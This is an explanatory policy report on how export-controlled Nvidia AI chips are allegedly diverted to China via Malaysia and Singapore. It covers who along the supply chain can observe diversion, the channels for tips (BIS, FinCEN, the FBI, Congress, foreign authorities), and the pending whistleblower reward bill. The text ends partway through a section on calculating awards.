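# Tips, whistleblowers and competitor complaints as a way to detect the diversion of export-controlled AI chips

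## How AI chips are diverted through third countries, and who can see it

Advanced AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and since 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China. Some sellers have still supplied Chinese buyers through other countries. This is called diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a destination, user or use that the export rules do not allow, usually by declaring a false destination.

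On paper, the sale of a diverted server looks like an ordinary sale to a company in Malaysia or Singapore. Officials may learn of the diversion from a tip, which is information about a possible violation that someone voluntarily sends to an authority or a company. Competitors, suppliers, outside analysts and employees of the firms involved can all send tips. How much a tip reveals depends on what its sender could see, which in turn depends on how the chips travel and what exactly the rules forbid.

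### Which chips and which destinations

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports from the United States and re-exports (shipments of the same goods from one foreign country to another). Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point to BIS's relatively small budget and outdated technology, and doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would fully close the gap in its resources.

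The controls apply to chips above certain performance levels and to the servers that contain them. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a score for how much arithmetic a chip can do. Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200, which recur in the smuggling cases, are all controlled, although Nvidia now sells more powerful chips.

The United States can license some AI chip exports to China. Since 15 January 2026, when the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter must ship from the United States, have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and keep shipments to China at or below half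 of what it ships to US customers. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to more powerful chips and to any re-export to China from a third country. US chipmakers have won approval to sell about 880,000 of the less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to congressional records described in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Actual deliveries may be lower.

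Someone who sees an H200 in a Chinese server room can no longer treat it as proof of a violation, because a chip shipped lawfully from the United States under a licence looks the same as one brought illegally through Kuala Lumpur without a licence.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. A sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needs a licence even if the servers never leave Malaysia. Quartz (2026) dated the requirement to November 2023 and asked whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had obtained chips regardless.

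For other buyers, the destination-based licence requirement covered about 40 countries until November 2026, by the count in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not among them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added those three, Indonesia and Brazil. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. US-headquartered recipients in the five added countries are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November rule also goes beyond chip shipments by restricting overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

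### How a lawful sale becomes a violation

Before that change, an American firm could send H100 servers to an independent Malaysian company without a licence. But if the Malaysian company resold the servers to a buyer in Shanghai, that re-export needed a US licence, and the company was liable if it didn't get one, even though it was not American. US agencies describe this principle as "the law follows the goods".

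Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders must have "knowledge" of a plan to divert to be liable for what resellers do later. But warning signs in a transaction, which BIS calls red flags, create a duty to inquire, and BIS does not let exporters "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. A seller who knows from the start that China is the real destination needs a licence for China, even if the shipment is labelled for another country.

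The November rule makes it easier to notice when a controlled server is shipped without a required licence. A forwarder handling one bound for Kuala Lumpur can now ask for the licence, or the basis for an exemption, before the server goes anywhere suspicious. For a shipment from 2024, a missing licence is not by itself evidence of a violation, so a report also needs some information about where the goods went next or who they were really for.

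### One alleged route, step by step

The most detailed recent example is the case against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer Inc., a technology company in the City of Industry, California. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced Lui's arrest on 1 October 2026 on three counts. A grand jury had indicted him two days earlier, according to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case*. The details below are prosecutors' allegations, which no court has tested, and Lui is presumed innocent.

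In January 2024 Lui sent a US manufacturer a purchase order for 27 servers at about $7.614 million (Hindustan Times, *Greg Lui DOJ charges*), or roughly $282,000 each. The servers contained H100 chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). To get orders like this accepted, Lui and others gave manufacturers false documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Buyers usually name users in an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what.

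The 27 servers then went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Their packing list indicated that they contained chips that required a licence for export to China. Freight-forwarding companies carried servers onward from Malaysia and Singapore to China. In March 2024, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to a buyer in China. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipment companies.

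Several parties each held part of the evidence for this transaction. The manufacturer had the purchase order and the shippers had the packing list, and each document, read alone, was consistent with an honest sale to Malaysia. The payments look odder, since a shipping company is not an obvious buyer of AI servers, but a bank would not have known what was in the crates. An alleged participant wrote the email that connected Kuala Lumpur to China. An FBI official thanked private sector partners for their help with the case, without saying what they had contributed.

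In other cases, the deception happens at a different point. Three defendants in a separate Justice Department case allegedly named Thai companies as the buyers of servers meant for China. GZERO Media reports that a ring in Texas allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on $160 million of chips with those of a made-up company. According to Outlook India, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in October 2026 that had been declared as electronic components. The Justice Department has also charged a co-founder of a US server manufacturer with helping to divert the company's own products, in a scheme that allegedly used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. In a case like this, an employee who takes concerns to management may be telling the people responsible.

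### What people along the route can see

A chip usually passes through several intermediaries between its maker and its final user. Avellar and Grunewald write that some customers buy directly from Nvidia and others from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Still others buy through resellers, which get their stock from a handful of large distributors. The resellers are numerous, small and spread around the world. Freight forwarders, warehouses, banks and data-centre operators also handle the goods or the money.

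The table lists people who work at these points or deal with them. Its entries are inferred from the documents that normally accompany a shipment and from cases in which charges were brought, and any given person may know more or less than their job suggests.

| Observer | What they can observe | What they cannot know from that position |
|---|---|---|
| Sales staff at a server builder, distributor or reseller | The buyer's name, the size of the order, the end-user statement, a buyer who shows no interest in installation or support | Whether the named user will keep the servers |
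| Compliance staff | Ownership checks, licence papers, earlier orders from the same buyer, a manager's decision to override a concern | Where the goods went after delivery, or whether a consistent set of documents is a consistent forgery |
| Freight forwarder | The consignee, the declared contents, the routing, a new booking from Kuala Lumpur to China | Who will use the goods, and often what is really in a sealed crate |
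| Warehouse worker | Labels, serial numbers, repacking, goods that leave again within days | The contract, the licence position, the final buyer |
| Data-centre technician | Whether servers arrived, whether they run, which customers use them | Where missing servers are, or who ultimately owns a customer |
| Bank | Who pays whom, how much and when, a payer who is not the named buyer | What the crates held and where they ended up |
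| Losing bidder | A rival's price or delivery date that seems impossible for lawful stock | Where the rival's stock came from, or whether the low price has an innocent cause |
| Repair firm | A serial number, and the place where that machine is now | How it got there, and whether a licence covered the journey |

Most of these people see only part of what happened. If a technician at the data centre named in an end-user statement finds that 27 servers are missing from the racks, the technician can say with some confidence that the declared destination is false. That is valuable evidence, but it doesn't establish diversion to China, because the servers could be late, in storage, or sold to another company nearby. The repair firm may know that a machine is in Shenzhen but not what its original paperwork declared.

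A manufacturer can trace a diverted machine to the customer who bought it by looking up its serial number. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically with the US government, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these filings are not public, so an outsider such as a losing bidder cannot check a suspicion against the declared destination. The people most likely to see the whole route work for the firm that organises it, such as a bookkeeper who handles both Malaysian invoices and Chinese payments.

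Some people who are well placed to notice diversion have a financial reason to overlook it. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to accept in-person inspections. GZERO Media reports that these checks often fall to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to sell.

### Moving chips and renting them

A Chinese company can use the computing power of an H100 without possessing one by renting time on chips in another company's data centre in Malaysia. It sends its data there and gets the results back over the internet. The law firm WilmerHale calls this "remote access" in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The practice is common. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to S&P Global figures that The Korea Times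 cites.

People who report smuggling can easily mistake rented computing for diversion. A technician in Johor who sees a Chinese firm training a model on H100s may conclude that the chips have been diverted, when the firm is renting access to them. For years such rentals appeared lawful. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the EAR, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that demand for chips then rose in the countries neighbouring China, where data centres could sell computing capacity to Chinese customers.

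The rule of 19 November 2026 changed this by adding a licence requirement, not a ban. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked sites, so splitting capacity between them does not avoid the requirement. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the restricted use.

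According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator also needs authorisation if it later starts using chips already installed to provide the restricted access. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt if the exporter files a report. A rental to a Chinese company in December 2026 may therefore be lawful because it is small, licensed, for an exempt purpose, or still within the transition period.

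The legality of older rentals is disputed. BIS now maintains that its existing control on chips "for an entity" based in China always covered some of them, including cases where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has told companies that read the rule more narrowly to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, a firm's own report that it may have broken the rules. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also lobbied for a new statute on remote access, apparently on the premise that it lacked the authority. A tip about a 2025 rental may therefore describe conduct that was legal, unlike a tip about H100s shipped to China without a licence that year.

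The most useful fact a witness can report is where the hardware is. If it is still in Malaysia, the next most useful facts are who bought it, which companies use it, who owns those companies and how much capacity they use. Some businesses face questions about both where their chips are and who uses them. One is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and former Nvidia partner that US authorities are investigating.

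### The scale of smuggling

The available figures measure different things and vary widely. The criminal cases are at the lower end. US prosecutors have brought roughly six, by GZERO Media's count. The Lui case ($300 million), the dummy-server case ($510 million), the Texas ring ($160 million) and a Taiwanese prosecution over 74 servers (about $40 million) add up to just over $1 billion. If each of Lui's 27 servers held the usual eight H100s, each chip cost about $35,000, including its share of the server's price, and $1 billion would buy roughly 30,000 chips. This estimate is rough and based on allegations. The true total for these cases could be several times larger, since The Korea Times describes the dummy-server case as a conspiracy over "billions of dollars" of servers.

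The upper estimate comes from an investigation by The Information, a technology news outlet. According to Outlook India's summary, a single network of companies in China and Singapore helped move around 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, into China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not verify the account. The implied price of about $31,000 a chip is close to the price in the Lui order, but that does not confirm the quantity. If the figure is right, one network helped move more than a quarter as many chips as the US government has approved for open sale to China.

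Neither number estimates the whole flow, and they may overlap, so adding them could count some chips twice. The criminal cases omit undetected shipments. The Information's figure covers one network and depends on reporting that others have not reproduced. Prosecutors have already alleged smuggling on the scale of tens of thousands of chips. A real total in the hundreds of thousands is much less certain.

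## Where a report can be sent

People who notice a suspicious shipment can report it to BIS, the Treasury, federal investigators, Congress, a foreign authority or the company involved. These channels differ in who may use them, what the reporter has to supply, whether the reporter can stay anonymous and what the recipient can do with the report.

### The BIS tip form and hotline

BIS enforces the rules that diversion breaks, so it is the natural first place to send a report. Businesses and the public can submit tips through an online form or by voicemail on an enforcement hotline, 1-800-424-2980. BIS's *Confidential Enforcement Lead/Tip Form* is only for possible violations involving US-origin goods or technology, or foreign-made items subject to US export controls. Nvidia's controlled chips qualify even though a Taiwanese company manufactures them.

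The reporter creates an entry for each company, group or person involved and can attach documents or images totaling up to 100 megabytes. BIS also asks whether the tip adds to an earlier one and whether the reporter has told any other agency. In a chip case, useful attachments would include a purchase order, a packing list or a photograph of a server's serial number.

People who submit tips to BIS can withhold their names, or give them and ask BIS to restrict who sees them inside the agency. BIS keeps names from the public whether or not someone asks for that restriction. A special agent from the Office of Export Enforcement, the investigative branch of BIS, can call a named source with further questions. BIS warns that it may be unable to investigate an anonymous tip that lacks detail. If an anonymous source writes only that "a company in Penang is sending chips to China", an agent has almost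 nothing to check. The agent could start work without speaking to the source if the tip included the consignee's name, a delivery date and some serial numbers.

The promise of confidentiality is based on section 4820(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that authorizes the controls. BIS says on the form that this section makes information from an investigation confidential, including the identity of anyone who sent a tip. Such information is also generally exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. However, the Commerce Secretary can release the information after determining that release is in the national interest, and congressional committees can request it. The law also can't stop an employer from guessing who sent a tip, for example when only two people in the office had seen the document.

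US agencies must estimate how much work their forms create for the public, and BIS's estimate gives a rough idea of how many reports it expects. A February notice in the Federal Register (2026) estimated 660 respondents a year, each spending 2 hours and 50 minutes, or 1,870 hours in all. BIS's *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a follow-up notice from May, gives the same figures.

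The 660 include companies that disclose their own violations as well as people who send tips, so the number of tips is lower, perhaps much lower. BIS gives no breakdown. The average time is also a poor guide to how long a tip takes, because it includes voluntary self-disclosures. A company preparing one has to go through its own records, which takes far longer than filling in a web page. BIS names only businesses as the affected public, so it is unclear whether it counted individual insiders.

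In the same notices, BIS discussed adding questions to its online tip form. It wrote in February that it would like to add them and in May that it will. It expects the questions to make the form easier to use and to help its staff sort tips more effectively, but neither notice lists them.

After evaluating a report, BIS can take no action, send a warning letter, propose charges and try to settle, bring charges if that fails, or refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. It can also put a foreign company on the Entity List. Exports of specified items to that company then need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS investigators can seek records and visit sites abroad with the host government's help. In the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, they sought Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and did an on-site check with Singaporean authorities a month later, according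 to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

BIS does not pay for tips, although a bill in Congress would have it do so.

### The Treasury's whistleblower programme

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that combats money laundering, does offer money to whistleblowers. FinCEN's *Whistleblower Program* lists four laws that the programme covers. The two that matter most here are the Bank Secrecy Act, which obliges banks and some other businesses to help detect money laundering, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of many US sanctions. The others are the Trading With the Enemy Act and a law on drug traffickers.

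FinCEN's proposed whistleblower program does not cover the law behind the chip controls. Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), a law firm's analysis, states that violations of Commerce's export controls are out of scope. An unlicensed shipment of H100s to Shenzhen would therefore not by itself qualify a tip for the program.

Even so, BIS has encouraged people to report export violations to FinCEN, because smugglers may also launder money or evade sanctions, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*. That paper is by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation that supports the bill to reward BIS tips. Under FinCEN's proposed rule for its programme, *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), an export penalty can count as a "related action" only if the Treasury or the Justice Department also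 wins a case under one of the four laws the programme covers. If BIS fines a reseller and nobody brings a money-laundering or sanctions case, the person who reported it gets nothing from FinCEN. A bookkeeper who knows that the money came through a chain of shell companies, and that a bank ignored it, has a stronger FinCEN tip than someone who knows only where the servers went.

Under the proposed rule, any individual, American or not, could be a whistleblower, but a company could not. A reseller that lost a bid could not apply, though one of its employees could. In *Submitting a Tip*, FinCEN asks for the names and contact details of everyone involved, a full account of what happened, how the person submitting the tip learned of it, and how much money was involved. It also asks people to describe any evidence they have and say where any other evidence is held. Staff confirm receipt and send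 a reference number, which lets even people who report anonymously follow up.

People can send anonymous tips with or without a lawyer. FinCEN suggests that those without one leave an email address or telephone number. Debevoise notes that anyone claiming an award anonymously would need a lawyer.

FinCEN can fine financial institutions and others that break the Bank Secrecy Act. In a chip case, its ability to pass tips on may be more useful, because a tip that falls outside FinCEN's own laws could still reach someone who can act on it. FinCEN already shares tips with the Treasury's sanctions office and the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section. The proposed rule would also let it share them with BIS and foreign law enforcement, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

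FinCEN's whistleblower programme is small so far. FinCEN estimates that it receives about 87 submissions a year across all the financial crimes in its remit. The programme has accepted submissions since May 2021 but had not publicly announced an award by April 2026, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026). At the end of November, awards were still on hold pending the final rule, according to The Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026).

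### Federal investigators and prosecutors

Four people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm told reporters that dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. They blamed interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. Frustrated BIS investigators began passing cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation of interference "completely false", and in November Commerce and Justice issued a joint statement crediting Commerce's work on Megaspeed. The sources are anonymous and the dispute is unresolved, but it gives someone with good evidence a reason to notify a second agency, which takes little effort.

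The FBI, part of the Justice Department, accepts tips from anyone by telephone or online, including anonymous ones. The department's Criminal Division also has a Corporate Whistleblower Pilot Program, through which people in the private sector can report violations, including import and export offences. The National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, an article promoting a law firm's services, describes the confidentiality offered as strict but conditional on following the right procedure.

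The article also mentions the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. It suits cases where someone has cheated the government of money, by evading tariffs or defrauding it on a contract. A smuggler who sells servers to a Chinese buyer has usually done neither, so the law will seldom fit a diversion case. Companies that want to confess should send their disclosures to the Justice Department's National Security Division, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *Race to Report*.

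Prosecutors can do much more with a tip than BIS can on its own. They can seek indictments and prison sentences, and use subpoenas to force companies to hand over records. *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that by 1 December 2026 prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness for information about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Super Micro servers. Someone who knows that a manufacturer holds a particular order file can therefore help by describing it precisely, even without a copy.

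Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, also pursues illegal exports. It takes tips from the public by telephone and online, and people can report without giving their names. Its agents have customs powers, including searching goods at the border without a warrant. It is therefore a sensible choice when a shipment is about to leave the country, such as servers in a warehouse near Los Angeles airport that are due to leave in two days, provided that the tip includes the location and the shipment's booking details.

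### Congressional committees

Anyone can write to a congressional committee, in any form. Committees can question witnesses under oath, demand documents and put pressure on an agency, but they cannot fine a smuggler or seize a server. On 1 December 2026, House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a closed session about export controls and chips reaching China. The interview was to be under oath, according to Singh's *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers*. Pressure from lawmakers also preceded Commerce's decision in November to resume adding companies to its trade blacklist, after what sources told CBS News was an 18-month gap.

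Committees are better suited to hearing a complaint that an agency has ignored good evidence than to stopping a particular shipment. Each committee decides how to treat a source's name and can publish what it receives, so a source should agree on terms with its staff before sending documents.

### Authorities in other countries

Foreign authorities can make arrests and seize goods in places where American agents cannot. But they enforce their own laws, and shipping a chip without a US licence may not break any of them.

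In early 2025, Singapore police arrested three men over servers worth $390 million, in a case that IAPS reports began with an anonymous tip. The police accused the men of false representation in shipments of Nvidia technology to Malaysia, and potentially on to China, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. A tip to the Singapore police is therefore more useful if it identifies who lied to the supplier and in which document. In June 2025, the police and a US Commerce official questioned Megaspeed's chair, Alice Huang, and the police confiscated her passport.

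Malaysia has a more direct rule. Since July 2025, its trade ministry has required a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin. Someone in Kuala Lumpur who knows that a crate is leaving without a permit can report a possible violation of Malaysian law. Customs officers can stop the crate at the airport, as they did when they seized 30 servers in October 2026.

In the Taiwanese case over 74 servers, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia employee. The indictment quotes a text message in which a defendant asks for a driver to bring a forklift. An insider at a Taiwanese firm who has seen such messages has information that rarely appears in shipping papers.

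The European Union and the United Kingdom control dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses. National authorities enforce the EU's rules in each member state. HM Revenue and Customs enforces the British rules and accepts anonymous reports. A report to any of these authorities needs to concern an export from that authority's own territory. The European Commission also has an online tool for anonymous tips, but it is for violations of EU sanctions, which diverting a server from Malaysia to China would not normally involve. How well these authorities protect a reporter's name depends on local law, because section 4820(h) binds only American officials.

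### Telling the company

Many companies have a hotline for employees, and some also accept reports from suppliers and customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has said that its members let employees report illegal diversion anonymously, though IAPS notes that the association has not specified which members do. A company can act faster than any government. It can hold a pending shipment, refuse new orders, look up serial numbers, send someone to inspect the site and disclose the problem to BIS, but it cannot search another firm's premises or compel anyone outside the company to answer questions.

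The main weakness of this channel is that the company receiving the report may be profiting from the sale and may have few people to handle the report. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its global trade compliance team, according to the investigation in The Business Times. The reporters calculated that Nvidia has spent more on lobbying in Washington since 2022 than on expanding that team. Nvidia says that by the summer of 2025 it had put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to. Shipping records show that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed over about the next eight months. The records suggest that the internal listing had little effect on what Megaspeed received, though they do not on their own establish that Nvidia itself made each sale.

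An employee might also worry about who else will hear about a report. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, oversees compliance. In August 2025 he asked Commerce investigators by email about their investigation of Megaspeed, then a large customer, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. The investigators declined to meet. There is no evidence that anyone changed the findings, and Megaspeed denies illegal transfers.

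Nvidia says it takes smuggling allegations seriously and is cooperating with the US investigation. On 30 November 2026 it promised to hire a chief compliance officer and announced a new vice-president for national security. It will also require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies each chip's location, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*.

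Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* says that Nvidia had earlier planned for the officer to report to a board committee. The officer will now report to the chief executive and the full board. John Busenbark, a management professor, told Reuters that the job was probably "more ceremonial than substantive". Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, considered the double reporting line normal and thought the real test was who could dismiss the officer and set the officer's pay. Nvidia has not said who holds those powers.

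Employees often try the company first, at least in finance. The best figures come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets and pays whistleblowers. The SEC made awards to 108 people in fiscal 2021, according to its *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2021). About 60 percent were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75 percent of those insiders, or roughly 50 people, had raised the matter internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew, according to the summary in Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Attracts Record Number of Tips and Pays Record Awards*. IAPS writes that three-quarters of whistleblowers that year tried internal channels before going to the SEC, but the finding covers only insiders who received awards.

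The figure also covers only people who won awards, and the SEC treats internal reporting as a reason for a larger award. It leaves out people whose company fixed the problem and people who gave up after a manager dismissed their concerns. It does show that telling the company first need not ruin a later case. In one of the SEC's examples, an internal report prompted the company to investigate and contributed to the SEC's decision to open its own investigation, and the person who made it received more than $28 million.

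### One employee's choice

Suppose a sales coordinator at a small reseller in Singapore is processing an order for 16 servers. The end-user statement names a data centre in Johor. The coordinator then sees an email in which the reseller's owner asks a freight forwarder to ship the same servers from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen on Friday. A company that appears nowhere in the order has paid the invoice.

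A report to the reseller would go to its owner. The server manufacturer has a hotline and could refuse the next order, but its local salesperson might call the owner to ask about it. BIS should get the whole story, and the coordinator could give their name, ask BIS to limit who sees it, and attach the end-user statement. But BIS may not read the tip by Friday. Malaysian customs could stop the crates if it had the booking details in time, and the Singapore police could look into the false statement to the manufacturer. The unexplained payment might justify a tip to FinCEN, and the coordinator should mention each of these reports on the BIS form. If giving a name feels too dangerous, an anonymous tip with the serial numbers and the Friday booking would still give an agent something to check.

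## Rewards and protection for insiders who report

The sales coordinator in Singapore would take a serious risk for no money, since BIS offers no rewards. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a bill that has passed the US Senate but not the House, is modelled on the SEC's whistleblower programme. It would have BIS give informants a share of the fines that result from their information, and would let them sue an employer who punished them for reporting. An insider's reward would depend largely on whether the US government could collect money from the company that broke the rules.

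### Where the bill stands

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the bill in April 2025. Representatives Kean and Johnson introduced a companion bill in the House that December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 1 on 22 April to send the companion, H.R. 6322, to the full House, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The Senate unanimously passed its own bill, S. 1473, on 20 May, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The House received S. 1473 the next day and held it at the desk without sending it to a committee, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. There is no sign that the House has voted on either bill since.

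Congress passes a defence bill every year, which offered another route for the whistleblower bill. In June, Representative Kean (2026) drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would have added a version of the whistleblower bill to the House's defence bill. The amendment does not seem to have reached the floor, since the entry under Kean's name in *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments, is for research on counter-drone technology. The House passed its defence bill in July (House Republicans, 2026).

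The House and Senate have since been negotiating a final defence bill. In November, lawmakers from both parties pressed for it to include three other chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December those three bills received the last approval they needed from congressional leaders. Neither article names the whistleblower bill, but negotiators had not yet released the final text and could still add it. If Congress does not enact the whistleblower bill before a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

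The delay gives insiders who already have evidence a reason to keep quiet until Congress settles which reports qualify for a reward. Kean's draft would reward reports about violations that happened before the law, but only if the reports arrived after the law took effect. Under that rule, someone who tells BIS today about a 2024 shipment would get nothing, but might collect millions by waiting. The Senate's text has no rule on this point.

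### Who could claim

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* defines a whistleblower as any individual who gives the Commerce Secretary, in practice BIS, information about a possible export-control violation. As under FinCEN's proposed rule, the person does not have to be American, and companies cannot claim an award. Two or more people can report jointly and split the award equally.

The definition excludes federal employees acting within their duties. It also excludes anyone on the Treasury's main sanctions list, the Entity List or the Denied Persons List, which names people BIS has barred from exporting. Kean's draft would let individuals on the Entity List claim a reward.

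Neither version excludes a person who took part in the scheme, so a bookkeeper who typed false end-user statements could in principle earn a reward for reporting them. This could help investigators, because the people who know the whole route often helped to run it. But the bill offers no immunity from prosecution, so the bookkeeper would be handing over evidence of their own crime.

The information must also be "original", which involves four conditions:

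- It comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis.
- BIS does not know it from any other source.
- It does not come solely from the news media, a court or administrative hearing, or a government report or investigation, unless the person was the source of the allegation there.
- The person volunteers it before any official asks.

The word "analysis" can cover someone who works out something new from public shipping records. Under the last condition, an employee who says nothing until a federal agent calls loses the reward.

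The condition about other sources could deny a reward to an honest person who reports internally first. Suppose a warehouse manager calls the employer's hotline, and the employer sends BIS a voluntary self-disclosure a week later. If the manager then writes to BIS, the agency already has the facts from someone else, and on a plain reading the manager's information is no longer original. Kean's draft fixes this with an exception for a whistleblower who was the original source. IAPS notes that the SEC programme can also reward people whose companies report themselves after an internal complaint.

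The same difficulty affects the case supporters cite to show how large awards could be. The Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Grunewald (2025) recounts in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that the research firm TechInsights discovered the connection and told TSMC, which then reported the violation to US authorities. IAPS calculates that, with a possible fine of $1 billion, the discoverers could have received $300 million. To qualify under the Senate's wording, an individual analyst would have had to write to BIS before TSMC did.

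### Compliance staff and the 120 days

Some of the people who are best placed to notice diversion would not normally qualify. The bill bars awards for information that a person obtained through any of these roles:

- officer, director, trustee or partner of an entity that handles a company's internal processes for legal violations
- employee of an entity that conducts the company's compliance work or internal audits
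- employee of a public accounting firm, for certain work that securities law requires

The bar probably exists because companies already pay these people to find violations, and a reward might tempt them to go to the government instead of fixing the problem. An outside audit firm is clearly an "entity that conducts compliance". It is less clear whether a manufacturer's own compliance department is one, so a compliance officer would be wise to assume that the bar applies.

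The bar has three exceptions. It does not apply if at least 120 days have passed since the person took the information to a supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. It also does not apply if the person reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation, or that reporting was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". This last exception fits chip smuggling poorly because the main harm is to national security and the company may be making money, though a lawyer could argue that a very large fine would harm the company.

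A compliance officer who warned the chief compliance officer on 1 March would reach the 120-day mark on 29 June. In the Lui case, the 27 servers allegedly arrived in China less than 120 days after the purchase order.

The text is unclear on whether the 120 days must pass before the officer writes to BIS or only before BIS pays. If only the payment has to wait, the officer could report on the first day and still be eligible for it. BIS could settle this in its rules. Either way, the bar affects only payment, so a compliance officer can report at once and would still have the bill's protection against retaliation.

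A separate rule excludes information obtained by breaking federal or state criminal law. The same three exceptions apply, which IAPS thinks may be too broad. Read literally, they would make a clerk who broke into a colleague's email account eligible if the clerk told a supervisor what was there and waited 120 days.

### From a fine to an award

An award would be 10 to 30 percent of the fine the government collects. BIS would set the percentage based on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, so the maximum award can be roughly estimated from the price of the shipment.

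The table uses the prices in the Lui indictment. The $2 million settlement is an invented figure.

| Violation | Largest civil fine | Amount collected | Award at 10 percent | Award at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server, $282,000 | $564,000 | $564,000 | $56,400 | $169,200 |
| 27 servers, $7.6 million | $15.2 million | $15.2 million | $1.52 million | $4.56 million |
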